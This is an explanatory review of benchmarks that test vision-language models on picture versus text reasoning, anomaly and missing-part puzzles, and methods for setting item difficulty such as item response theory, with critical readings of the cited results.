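AIQ's picture and word versions each have 39 items, all with five options. Unlike Figure Weights, the picture version has up to four scales instead of three, and some items include fractions of shapes, so the solver may have to work with numbers that aren't whole. Neither version has human scores, but *A massive dataset of the NeuroCognitive Performance Test, a web-based cognitive assessment* (Jaffe, Kaluszka and colleagues, 2022) includes results from 10,873 adults on a similar test called Scale Balance.

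The two AIQ versions share a mathematical framework, so any difference in scores should come mainly from the format. However, they may not contain the same 39 problems. The researchers mention fractional shapes only for the picture version, but their hard picture item also includes a hint to look at all four scales, which the hard word item lacks.

The table shows the accuracy of six Gemini models, from oldest to newest. The 95% confidence intervals in brackets give a rough range for what each model would score on a very large set of similar items.

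| Model | In words (%) | In pictures (%) | Gap (items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46.2 (30.8–61.5) | 30.8 (17.9–46.2) | 6 |
| 1.5 Pro | 61.5 (46.2–76.9) | 28.2 (15.4–43.6) | 13 |
| 2.5 Flash | 87.2 (74.4–94.9) | 69.2 (53.8–82.1) | 7 |
| 2.5 Pro | 89.7 (76.9–97.4) | 69.2 (53.8–82.1) | 8 |
| 3.0 Flash | 94.9 (82.0–100) | 92.3 (79.4–97.4) | 1 |
| 3.1 Pro | 97.4 (84.6–100) | 97.4 (87.1–100) | 0 |

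Guessing would score 20%, so the two Gemini 1.5 models may have done little more than guess when the puzzles were in pictures.

### Is there an architectural limit?

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models improved much more slowly on the picture version, and that this shows an architectural bias towards language. This fits the first four models reasonably well, but not the last two. The picture score rose by 23 points between 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Flash, and 3.1 Pro got 38 of the 39 items right in both versions. Over the whole series, accuracy rose by 67 points on the picture version and 51 on the text version.

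There are also few items, so each is worth 2.6 points. If we treat the two versions as independent samples, the 20.5-point gap for 2.5 Pro has a margin of error of about 17 points. The 15.4-point gap for 1.5 Flash has a margin of about 21, so it could be due to chance. All four older models did worse with pictures, which is better evidence than any single gap, though they all took the same items.

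The small number of items also makes it harder to be sure that the gap has closed. A model that makes only one mistake on each version is close to the maximum score, so harder items might reveal a gap again. But only a persistent gap would support a claim about fundamental limits, and this gap has not persisted. Even in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the average person on Figure Weights.

Google may have changed the architecture between generations, removing a limit that the older models had. The scores aren't enough to tell, because better training data would have the same effect on them. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues mention a lack of visual training data as an alternative explanation.

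### Counting the shapes

*Can Vision-Language Models Solve Visual Math Equations?* (Choudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest parallel to the AIQ comparison, and it suggests a simpler reason why pictures were harder. It tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four Qwen2.5-VL models on generated pairs of linear equations, with pictures of objects in place of the letters. For 7a + 3b = 33, for example, an image might show seven apples and three footballs, followed by the total.

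All six models solved fewer than 12% of these problems. When the images showed the same equations in ordinary letters and numerals, and the models worked in two steps, they solved over 97%. In a third version, with a numeral next to a single picture of each object, they averaged 64%.

The main problem was counting. The two models tested on naming the objects were right over 90% of the time, but accuracy at counting them fell from 74% for 2–5 objects to 9% for 16–20. Even when the models didn't have to count, they got about a third of the answers wrong. Harder algebra also lowered scores. Accuracy on the equations in letters and numerals fell from 98% with two unknowns to 70% with three.

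The AIQ example never has more than five of one shape on a scale, so each group is easier to count, but there are more groups. A drawing of that item would have ten groups of shapes on the scales, excluding the answer options. If a model read each group correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would read all ten correctly only about 60% of the time. At 99% per group, it would read all ten correctly about 90% of the time. A small improvement in perception can therefore look like a big improvement in reasoning, which may partly explain the change between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.

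### From printed text to everyday scenes

Other researchers have compared words and pictures using very different kinds of picture. The smallest change from plain text is to print the same words in an image. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, did this with systems of linear equations. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, did it with mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions.

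Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, argue that printed text mainly tests whether a model can recognise symbols. They chose four subjects that already have both a text notation and a visual one. A chess position, for example, can be written as a string of characters or drawn as a board.

*GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in replacing text with pictures. It turns 1,319 primary-school word problems into series of cartoon scenes, averaging four per problem. The solver has to count objects, read price signs and infer, for example, that someone handing over money is buying something.

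| What the images contain | Model | In words (%) | In pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed linear equations | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| Printed linear equations | GPT-5-mini | 98.7 | 97.3 |
| Printed mathematics problems | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 |
| Printed science questions | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Chess boards, molecules, sheet music and graphs | GPT-5 | 80.4 | 63.2 |
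| Everyday scenes | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.7 | 59.1 |
| Everyday scenes | GPT-5 | 95.0 | 30.1 |

The rows differ in difficulty as well as format, but the gap tends to be larger when the picture is less like text. AIQ's scales are among the more text-like pictures, because they show every relation explicitly and contain only a few simple shapes. This would explain why the newest Gemini models have almost no gap on AIQ, while Gemini 3 Pro loses 37 points on everyday scenes.

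People scored 91% on the scenes, so the pictures contain enough information, but they leave the solver to infer things that the original problems state outright. To test how much this matters, Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4o written descriptions of the scenes. It scored 55%, compared with 95% on the original problems and 30% on the pictures. About 40 points of the 65-point drop therefore occurred even when the model didn't have to interpret an image. Among Gemini 3 Pro's errors on the pictures, 53% were failures to infer something implied, 43% were misreadings of something visible and 4% were mathematical.

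*TokenSwap* (2026) mixes the two formats by replacing some of the words in a question with pictures. Replacing one word lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing more lowered it by around 20. Adding blank images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point, so the extra input length from the images wasn't the cause.

In *M3Kang* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, people found problems with figures easier than those without, while models did better without figures. People may not need to turn a problem into words to solve it. McCrea and Robinson describe three adults who could still reason mathematically despite extensive damage to the left side of the brain, which usually handles language.

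### Closing the gap by training

The best evidence on whether the gap is architectural comes from retraining models without redesigning them, and the clearest results so far are for printed text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B solved 94% of a set of primary-school word problems as text but only 31% as images. When it first copied out the words and then solved its own copy as a separate task, it scored 95%. The model could evidently read the problems and do the mathematics, but it did much worse when it had to do both at once.

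The researchers attribute this to models reasoning less when a problem is shown as an image. Most of the seven models they tested gave much shorter answers to images, often skipping the step-by-step working. The researchers then trained two models on images of the problems, paired with the reasoning each model had produced for the text versions. Accuracy on images then matched or exceeded accuracy on text, with no change to the architecture. Lau and colleagues trained models on problems that the models had solved as text but failed as images. One version of this training raised the accuracy of a small model, InternVL3.5-1B, from 37.3% to 43.9% on printed mathematics, close to its 45.1% on text.

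The gap also varies more than one would expect if it were built into this kind of model. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), printing the text in an image lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score by 25.5 points, but lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of about the same size, by only 2.7. Newer models aren't always less affected. *VisTIRA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 lost 6 points on mathematics problems, slightly more than the 5.4 lost by Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sun and colleagues found that changing the font alone could shift accuracy by up to 38 points, so a gap measured with one style of picture may be quite different with another.

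Models' performance on everyday scenes has been harder to improve. Yuan and colleagues tested five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that other teams had trained to reason better. These versions averaged three to four points higher than the original model on three established tests of visual mathematics, but 0.4 points lower on GSM8K-V. None of that training was designed for stories told in pictures, so more suitable training might still work.

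## How do odd-one-out and missing-part puzzles work?

In odd-one-out and missing-part puzzles, the solver must find something unusual in a picture. AI researchers often call this anomaly detection, a term that covers three tasks with quite different demands.

| Task | Example | What the solver mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spot an object that looks different | One red disc among green ones | Eyesight good enough to see the contrast |
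| Find the item that breaks a shared rule | One shape whose dots don't match its sides | Comparison across all the items |
| Notice that something is missing | A face without a nose | Knowledge of how things normally look |

A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so a score for "anomaly detection" means little unless the task is specified.

### Spotting an object that looks different

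People find a red disc among green ones almost at once. Psychologists call this pop-out, and *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) attributes it to an early stage of vision that processes the whole scene in parallel. According to *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024), adding more green discs doesn't slow people down, because no other disc shares the red one's colour. The search is harder when the odd object has no unique feature. For example, a single green L among many red Ls and green Ts shares its shape with the other Ls and its colour with the Ts, so the solver has to check each object for the combination.

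Dahou, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious*, tested models on pictures in which one object should stand out. Their benchmark, SalBench, reuses two older collections. One has 2,514 computer-drawn grids in which a single object differs from the rest in colour, size or orientation. The other has 2,001 photographs of similar objects, one of which stands out. This object can also differ in shape, pattern, focus or location, often in several ways at once.

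The model gets a list of features and has to name every one in which an object differs from the others, but it doesn't have to say which object is odd. The metric is F1, which falls when a model names a wrong feature or leaves out a right one. GPT-4o scored 89.2 on the grids but 47.6 on the photographs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about the same.

The score of 47.6 is the average of seven scores, one for each feature, so rare features count as much as common ones. GPT-4o scored 95.5 on colour, 52.4 on shape and 51.7 on orientation, but between 30 and 36 on location, pattern, size and focus. Colour differs in more than 80% of the photographs, while focus and location seldom do. GPT-4o therefore usually identified the most common difference, but it named exactly the right set of features for only 45% of the photographs.

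Choosing the right set is partly a matter of judgement. For example, if a green apple among red ones is also slightly smaller, it's unclear whether the answer should include size. The results include no human scores, and Dahou and colleagues say that people find differences in focus difficult too. Neither giving GPT-4o the coordinates of the odd object (47.3) nor drawing a red box around it (42.6) helped. Unless the model couldn't use these hints, it had more trouble describing the object than finding it. The evidence from photographs therefore doesn't fully support the paper's title.

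The grids are easier to interpret because only one feature differs in each. The table shows how often GPT-4o named it correctly. Colour distance is measured on the RGB scale, where red, green and blue each run from 0 to 255.

| Feature | Large difference | Correct (%) | Small difference | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 60 to 90 degrees | 96 | Up to 30 degrees | 99 |
| Colour | Distance over 100 | 100 | Distance up to 50 | 66 |
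| Size | Under 0.3 or over 3 times the area | 93 | 0.5 to 1.5 times the area | 37 |

GPT-4o clearly followed the instructions, and failed mainly when a difference in colour or size was slight. The number of other objects affected its scores for some features but not for others. Its colour score was about the same in photographs with fewer than seven other objects (88) as in those with more than 25 (90), as one would expect if an odd colour stands out however many objects surround it. Its pattern score fell from 57 to 29.

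The researchers also trained four smaller models on a large set of generated grids, but these models scored only about 16 to 19 on the benchmark's grids. A model that gave the same answer every time would score about 17, because the three features are about equally common in the grids, so the training had probably failed altogether. This is a simpler explanation than the one Dahou and colleagues give, which is that current architectures and training methods are unsuited to the task. The low scores are weak evidence about architecture, since Qwen2-VL-72B, an ordinary vision-language model, scored 88.8 on the same grids.

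### Finding the item that breaks a rule

In a harder odd-one-out puzzle, nothing pops out. Consider these five figures, which all have the same colour and size.

| Figure | Shape | Sides | Dots inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Triangle | 3 | 3 |
| B | Square | 4 | 4 |
| C | Pentagon | 5 | 5 |
| D | Hexagon | 6 | 5 |
| E | Heptagon | 7 | 7 |

The intended answer is D, because every other figure has as many dots as sides. Nobody could tell this from D alone, so the solver has to compare the figures, find the rule that most of them follow, and check which one breaks it.

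However, B is also defensible, since it is the only figure with an even number of dots. It is arguably the better answer, because its rule involves only the dots, while D's involves both dots and sides. A matrix puzzle can have rival answers too, but the solver can test a rule against each complete row. In an odd-one-out puzzle, the figures are both the evidence and the answer options, so any unintended quirk of a figure can make it look like the answer.

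Giving D four dots instead of five fixes the puzzle, because B and D then both have an even number and only the mismatch between dots and sides picks out a single figure. More generally, test makers have to control the attributes that aren't part of the rule, either by keeping each one the same in every figure or by making sure that no value appears only once. If the five figures came in two colours, for example, there should be two of one colour and three of the other.

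A computer program can reliably generate odd-one-out puzzles. *OddGridBench* (2026) has 1,400 generated grids of icons for testing models. The odd icon differs from the others in colour, size, rotation, position or a combination of these. The program records the settings for every picture, so researchers can check exactly what differs and by how much.

The usual safeguard for handmade puzzles is to have people solve them. *VRIQ* includes 255 odd-one-out puzzles, some with geometric figures and some with everyday objects. Two people solved each puzzle independently, and the researchers kept it only if both reached the same unique answer. For the puzzles with everyday objects, the researchers also checked that no answer stood out for a reason unrelated to the rule.

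Agreement between two solvers is weak evidence that a puzzle has only one good answer. If two answers are equally tempting and each solver notices only one, they will agree half the time by chance. Five solvers would all agree only one time in 16. Ambiguity doesn't seem to be a big problem in *VRIQ*, though, because other volunteers later gave the expected answer 92% of the time on the geometric puzzles. The remaining 8% is far too little to explain why three leading models of 2026 scored between 30% and 65%.

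### Noticing something unusual in a real scene

In a photograph of everyday life, the solver usually has to know the rule already, because the picture doesn't show it. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) collects 361 pictures from Reddit forums such as r/mildlyinfuriating and r/mildlyconfusing. Of these, 309 contain at least one anomaly and 52 are normal. The 334 anomalies include missing or unexpected objects, objects with a strange colour or shape, things in the wrong place, breaks in a pattern, and signs with contradictory text. The collection mixes missing-part problems with others closer to odd-one-out puzzles.

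It is especially hard to ensure that a puzzle has only one answer when it uses a real scene, because nobody designed the scene. Five paid annotators looked at each picture and described anything anomalous. Experts then combined the descriptions, and the researchers left out pictures in which the anomaly was debatable. Three people also rated how severe, surprising and hard to spot each anomaly was.

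Models had to describe the anomalies in their own words. GPT-4o then judged whether each description matched one from the annotators, and its judgements agreed with a person's on 90% of 50 sample pairs. GPT-4o was also the best of the eight models tested, with an F1 score of 51.2, or 56.6 with a multi-step reasoning prompt. It did best on anomalies that people found surprising and easy to spot.

Models did far better when the researchers told them what the anomaly was and asked why it was unusual. All eight gave a satisfactory explanation more than 80% of the time. The gap between detecting and explaining was greatest for missing objects, with 28% detected but 95% explained. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it when they process a picture. That is plausible, but the explanation task is also much easier because the model doesn't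 have to find the anomaly. People can also overlook a missing shadow and still explain, once told, why there should be one.

GPT-4o usually failed to locate an anomaly even when the researchers gave it the correct description. They asked it for a box around the anomaly, then divided the area its box shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. This overlap was at least 10% for only 22% of the boxes.

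### AIQ Anomaly Detection

The AIQ Benchmark's Anomaly Detection subtest contains only missing-part puzzles and is modelled on Picture Completion. To make its 49 items, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used Google's image generator, Imagen 3, to create complete pictures, including line drawings and realistic scenes. They then removed an essential element from each in Photoshop.

With this method, the test makers know exactly what they removed. However, image generators make mistakes, so a picture might also lack something else by accident. The researchers analysed how item difficulty affected models' scores, but they don't report testing people on the items.

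Each item has four options. In an easy one, the answer is "nose", and the other options are lips, sweater and hair. In a hard one, the answer is "backpack straps", and the others are shoe, shirt sleeve and hair. In Picture Completion, the solver has to think of the missing part, but here the solver can look for the four named things and choose the one that isn't there. This may be why Gemini 1.5 Flash got more than half of the items right, despite scoring at the bottom of the human range on Picture Completion.

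The chance level is 25%. The table shows the results for six Gemini models, from oldest to newest, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Correct out of 49 | Accuracy (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 26 | 53.1 | 38.8–67.3 |
| 1.5 Pro | 27 | 55.1 | 40.8–69.4 |
| 2.5 Flash | 26 | 53.1 | 38.8–67.3 |
| 2.5 Pro | 31 | 63.3 | 49.0–75.5 |
| 3.0 Flash | 34 | 69.4 | 55.1–81.6 |
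| 3.1 Pro | 39 | 79.6 | 65.3–89.8 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues write in their abstract that this kind of ability "remained largely stagnant". That describes the first three models well but not the whole series, in which mistakes fell from 23 to 10. Each step of three to five items could be luck. But the total rise of 26.5 points has a margin of error of about 18, even if we treat the first and last scores as independent samples, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

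Accuracy did improve less on Anomaly Detection than on the other two visual subtests. It rose by 51 points on Pattern Completion and even more on the scale-balancing pictures. However, the first model had much less room to improve on Anomaly Detection, and the last model scored almost the same on it as on Pattern Completion (80.0%). The paper's discussion section mentions "slower performance improvement", which is a better description. It also suggests that scaling up data and computing power may not be enough to solve problems of this kind. The scores don't rule that out, but they rose steadily over the last four models, which hardly supports it.

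### A harder test of missing parts

*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, provides better evidence of a lasting weakness. It pairs 452 edited pictures with the real photographs they were made from. Each edit removes one essential part of an object, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. The question names the part and asks whether it is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

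In October 2026, the researchers tested nine models released that year. Each model answered correctly for at least 94% of the original pictures, but recognised that the part was missing in only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 70%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47%. All nine failed on the same 73 edited pictures.

Three people gave the right answer for 98% of the edited pictures. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers re-edited any picture that at least two of the three got wrong. People may also have noticed traces of the editing, which they rated 2.8 on average, where 1 meant no sign and 5 meant obvious. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of at least 28 points.

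Recent models do much worse here than Gemini 3.1 Pro did on AIQ, possibly because the pictures are harder, but the questions also differ. AIQ's question reveals that something is missing, so a model only has to decide which of four things is least likely to be in the picture. Luo and colleagues leave open the possibility that nothing is missing.

*Seeing is Believing* (2026), which tests models on pictures that conflict with common sense, has strict rules about such hints. The question must not suggest that anything is unusual, and the distractors must be answers that common sense would suggest. AIQ's items give more help than these rules allow. A solver who knows that something is missing will look at the picture differently from one who has no reason to suspect it.

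### How much knowledge does a missing-part puzzle need?

Missing-part puzzles require some knowledge, as the missing shadow showed, but it is usually so common that it doesn't distinguish between solvers. Nearly everyone knows that a backpack has straps, and the models seem to know such things too. They could explain almost all the missing objects in the Reddit pictures, and they recognised nearly all the parts in the unedited photographs. Most of their failures must therefore have another cause.

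Knowing what objects usually look like may make the puzzle harder. Almost every bicycle in a model's training data has a handlebar, so "there is a handlebar" is normally a safe answer, whatever the picture shows. The errors Luo and colleagues found fit this explanation. When models were wrong about a missing part, they described it as clearly visible more often than as hard to see. The researchers also asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without being told which one to look for, and the models listed the missing part for 20% to 49% of the edited pictures. When the researchers told the models that an object detector hadn't found the part and asked them to reconsider, 44% to 85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong, depending on the model.

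Missing-part puzzles seem to test whether a solver can see what is in a picture even when it conflicts with what is normal. This ability is useful in safety inspections, for example, but it isn't the same as working out an unfamiliar rule. In a matrix of abstract figures, the solver has no expectation of a normal answer that could mislead them.

Some pictures also require knowledge that not everyone shares. One model tested on *CAVE* labelled a star next to button 1 in a lift as an anomaly, although such a star commonly marks the ground floor. Someone from a country where lifts don't have these stars might make the same mistake. Bhagwatkar and colleagues identified four anomalies in their collection that may look strange only from a Western point of view. Pictures with a missing nose or backpack strap are less likely to depend on such knowledge.

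Odd-one-out puzzles can depend on knowledge in the same way. If the pictures show an apple, a pear, a banana and a turnip, the solver has to know that a turnip isn't a fruit. A puzzle with polygons and dots needs only counting and comparison, even though both puzzles have the same format.

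## How are difficulty levels set?

A test needs both easy and hard items to measure weak and strong solvers, so its makers have to know how hard each item is. They can build difficulty into the design, ask people to rate the items, or give the items to test-takers and count the right answers. AI researchers have used all of these methods, and the results don't always match.

### Building difficulty into the design

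The best-known account of what makes a matrix puzzle hard comes from Carpenter, Just and Shell's 1990 study of Raven's advanced test. The psychologists recorded where college students looked and what they said as they worked, and analysed their mistakes. They found that students broke each puzzle into parts and worked out the rules one at a time.

Carpenter and colleagues sorted the rules into five types. Three of them are also in RAVEN: constant, progression and distribution of three. In the fourth, the third panel in a row shows the figures from the first two panels added together, or one subtracted from the other. The fifth is distribution of two (PGM's XOR rule), in which each figure appears in two of the three panels in a row. It is especially hard to spot because the solver has to treat the absence of a figure as part of the pattern.

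Difficulty depends on the number of rules as well as their type. A solver who has worked out that the answer contains six squares has to remember this while looking for the rule about shade. Each extra rule therefore adds to the load on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. A puzzle is also harder if it isn't obvious which figures in a row correspond to each other.

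To test their account, the psychologists wrote two computer programs, one that performed like the median student and one that performed like the best. The better program could find more abstract rules, such as distribution of two, and kept track of its goals more effectively. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that these two abilities account for most of the difference between high and low scorers.

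Makers of item generators can use this account to control difficulty. With IMak, which generates tests for people, a test maker chooses which rules go into each puzzle, and adding a rule should make the puzzle harder.

Other design choices make an item harder without necessarily requiring more reasoning. For example, the fourth scale in AIQ's hardest balance pictures adds a relation to combine with the others, but it also adds more shapes to count.

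*PuzzleBench* makes puzzles harder mainly by giving the solver more to look at. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates six kinds of puzzle and used it to make 11,840 items.

| Puzzle | Question | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Icon Connect | How many times does this icon appear? | Larger grid, arrangement of the icons |
| Hanzi Matrix | How many different Chinese characters are there? | Larger grid, characters that look alike |
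| Word Search | Does the grid contain this word? | Larger grid, placement of the word |
| Grid Sum | What do the numbers add up to? | Larger grid, choice of numbers |
| Jigsaw | Which tile is missing from the picture? | More tiles, picture size |
| Difference Hunt | How many differences are there between two pictures? | Subtler differences (five levels), picture size |

The grids range from three by three to nine by nine. Four models from 2024 and early 2025 generally became less accurate as the grids grew, although the smallest, InternVL2.5-8B, had erratic results. The decline doesn't show that the models had trouble with harder reasoning, because small misreadings add up, as in the scale-balancing pictures. A model that misread one cell in a hundred would read all 81 cells of the largest grid correctly only 44% of the time.

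The answer format can also affect difficulty a lot. In Grid Sum, GPT-4o scored 67% when the correct answer was always option B, 26% when its position was random, and 7% when there were no options. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55%, 35% and 4%. A tendency to choose B may explain part of the first drop, and the second shows how much easier it is to pick a sum from a list than to calculate it. A difficulty level based only on grid size would not account for either effect.

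### Asking people to rate the items

Another approach is to have people try each item and record how hard they find it. Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) did this in *VISUALPUZZLES*, a benchmark of 1,168 four-option puzzles. They took the puzzles from textbooks, the Chinese civil service examination and earlier benchmarks, leaving out any that needed specialist knowledge. Annotators timed themselves on each puzzle and labelled it easy, medium or hard.

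| Level | Time needed | With text options | With picture options | Inductive puzzles (both formats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Under 1 minute | 233 | 300 | 10 |
| Medium | 1 to 3 minutes | 233 | 224 | 72 |
| Hard | Over 5 minutes, or gave up | 33 | 145 | 127 |

The last column counts inductive puzzles, in which the solver has to find a general rule from a pattern, as in a matrix. The other categories are algorithmic, analogical, deductive and spatial.

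This method works for any kind of puzzle, including those with no countable rules or grid cells. However, the labels depend on the rater, since someone who has practised for the civil service examination will solve its puzzles faster than a beginner. The levels also leave a gap, because a puzzle that takes four minutes is neither medium nor hard.

The labels predicted how well other people would do. Song and colleagues gave 70 college-level volunteers each a random selection of the puzzles. Accuracy fell from 93% at the easy level to 73% at the hard level on puzzles with text options, and from 92% to 40% on puzzles with picture options. Models generally did worse on harder puzzles too. At the hard level, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58% with text options and 20% with picture options, where guessing would score 25%.

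Song and colleagues conclude that picture options make a puzzle considerably more complex. But the comparison at the hard level is misleading because the two groups contain different kinds of puzzle. Of the 145 hard puzzles with picture options, 127 are inductive, while none of the 33 with text options are. Inductive puzzles were the hardest category for people, with a median score of 50%. At the easy level, which has few inductive puzzles, people did almost equally well with both kinds of option. The type of reasoning may therefore explain much of the gap at the hard level.

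Some of the other results at the hard level come from very few puzzles. Song and colleagues point out that Llama-3.2-90B scored only 10% on hard analogies, which is one correct answer out of ten. They also note that two models did better on algorithmic puzzles as the difficulty rose, but the hard level has only nine of these, so this could easily be luck.

### Counting right answers

The most direct measure of an item's difficulty is its pass rate, the share of test-takers who get it right. The pass rate is easy to calculate, but it depends on who takes the test. The same item might have a pass rate of 80% among engineering students and 40% among ten-year-olds.

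Item response theory deals with this by placing test-takers and items on one scale. It gives each test-taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and uses the gap between them to predict the chance of a right answer. A common version has three parameters for each item. Ormerod and Kim (2026) use it in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*. The probability P of a right answer is

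P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where e is a constant, about 2.718, and the other symbols have these meanings:

- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. Researchers usually set the scale so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale.
- a is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with ability.
- c is the guessing parameter, the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right. For a five-option item, it is usually about 0.2.

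Suppose a fairly able person (θ = 1) tries an item of average difficulty (b = 0) with a = 1 and c = 0.2. The exponent is −1 × (1 − 0) = −1, and e^(−1) is about 0.37. The fraction is 0.8 / 1.37, or about 0.58, and adding 0.2 gives P ≈ 0.78. The table compares this item with a harder one and a more discriminating one, all with c = 0.2.

| Ability (θ) | a = 1, b = 0 | Harder: a = 1, b = 1 | More discriminating: a = 2, b = 0 |
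|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 0.60, halfway between guessing and certainty. The more discriminating item is better at separating people just below average from those just above it, but it barely separates two very able people, because both will get it right.

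Nobody can observe abilities or difficulties directly, so a computer searches for the values that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Only the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (b) affects the probability of a right answer, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point, such as the average ability of the group.

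Estimating three parameters for every item takes a lot of answers. Ormerod and Kim had an average of about 2,860 student answers per item, and at least 860 for each. A benchmark may be run on only ten or twenty models, many of them successive versions of the same model. This makes item response theory harder to use for AI than for people, and researchers often have to simplify it.

### A simpler model of AIQ's items

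Galatzer-Levy and colleagues analysed the AIQ scores with a generalized linear mixed model, which uses the Gemini version, the subtest and the individual item to predict whether an answer is right. The model is very similar to a version of item response theory that gives every item the same discrimination and ignores guessing, although they don't call it that.

The model estimates how much items vary in difficulty within a subtest. Here, a hard item is one standard deviation above the average difficulty, and an easy item is one standard deviation below it. For an average subtest, the published estimates imply the following chances of a right answer.

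| Item | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 92 | 99.8 |
| Average | 64 | 99 |
| Hard | 22 | 94 |

The gap between an easy item and a hard one is 3.7 on the statistical model's scale, almost as large as the 3.95 gap between the oldest model and the newest. A subtest's score therefore depends heavily on its mix of easy and hard items. With more hard items, Gemini 1.5 Flash would score much lower, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only slightly lower.

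The statistical model doesn't account for guessing, so its predictions are unreliable for the hardest items. For an item two standard deviations harder than average, it predicts that Gemini 1.5 Flash has a 4% chance of answering correctly. But all of AIQ's items have four or five options, so random guessing would be right 20–25% of the time.

### Is AIQ in order of difficulty?

AIQ's items are meant to get harder within each subtest. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used the models' answers to check this in two ways.

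For the first check, they compared accuracy on the first third of the items, the first two thirds and the whole subtest. To estimate the uncertainty in each figure, they bootstrapped the results 2,000 times, each time drawing a new random sample with repeats allowed and recalculating the average. In most subtests, accuracy was close to the maximum on the first third and fell as they included later items. The bootstrapped averages also spread out, and their distribution became closer to a bell curve.

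The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the later items are harder for models as a group. The bell curve is less informative, although the researchers take it as a sign that the subtests behave like traditional psychological tests. Averages of many answers tend to form a bell curve on any test unless nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so the shape mainly confirms that the full subtests aren't too easy.

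For the second check, the researchers plotted accuracy against each item's position and measured the slope. Accuracy fell significantly in every subtest except Vocabulary, where it stayed flat. The makers had set the difficulty of the vocabulary items by word frequency, reasonably assuming that people are less likely to know rare words. Language models are trained on so much text that rarity hardly affects them. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the weakest of the six Gemini models on this subtest, got only 8 of the 184 words wrong. With so few mistakes, even a real effect of rarity would be hard to detect.

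A downward slope shows that the order is roughly right on average, but individual items could still be far out of place. The slope also doesn't show why the later items are harder. Because no people took the test, neither check shows whether the order would be right for humans.

### Does the item need the picture?

A single difficulty value can also hide how a model finds the answer. Some questions in visual benchmarks are easy because a model can answer them from the text alone. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (March 2026), Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues address this by asking models each question four times: with both the picture and the text, with only the picture, with only the text, and with neither. With neither, the model had to guess from the instructions or the answer options.

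Their method starts with an item's difficulty when the model sees neither the picture nor the text. It then estimates how much easier the item becomes with the picture, with the text, and with the combination of the two. Here are two invented items that are equally hard in the normal format.

| What the model sees | Difficulty of item 1 | Difficulty of item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| Picture only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
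| Text only | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In item 1, the picture and the text each make the item 0.5 easier. That would leave a difficulty of 3, but the actual difficulty is 1, so combining them lowers it by another 2. Item 2 is already easy with the text alone, and combining the two adds nothing. Ordinary item response theory, using only the last row, would treat the items as the same. Uebayashi and colleagues call the extra effect of the combination "cross-modal difficulty". The name is confusing because a higher value means that having both sources makes the item easier.

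The method also estimates each model's separate abilities with pictures, with text and with combining the two. The researchers applied it to 24 models and the general benchmarks MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench. One MMMU question with low cross-modal difficulty was about a work of art, and a model could answer it from knowledge of artists without looking at the picture.

The method was tested by doubling the size of each benchmark with bad questions, made by swapping pictures or text between items. The method should avoid these when choosing a smaller set of questions. When it selected half of the enlarged MMMU, 24% of its choices were bad questions, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. A simple version of the method needed 3% of the questions to rank the models almost as the original benchmark did (a rank correlation of 0.9, where 1 means identical order).

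The results agreed less well with human answers. Nine crowd workers answered each of 200 questions per benchmark with the picture, the text or both. The rank correlation between a question's cross-modal difficulty and how much people gained from having both was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. These figures don't support using the method to tell whether a person would need the picture, but they don't show that it is wrong, because the workers often disagreed with each other, especially on MMMU and MathVista.

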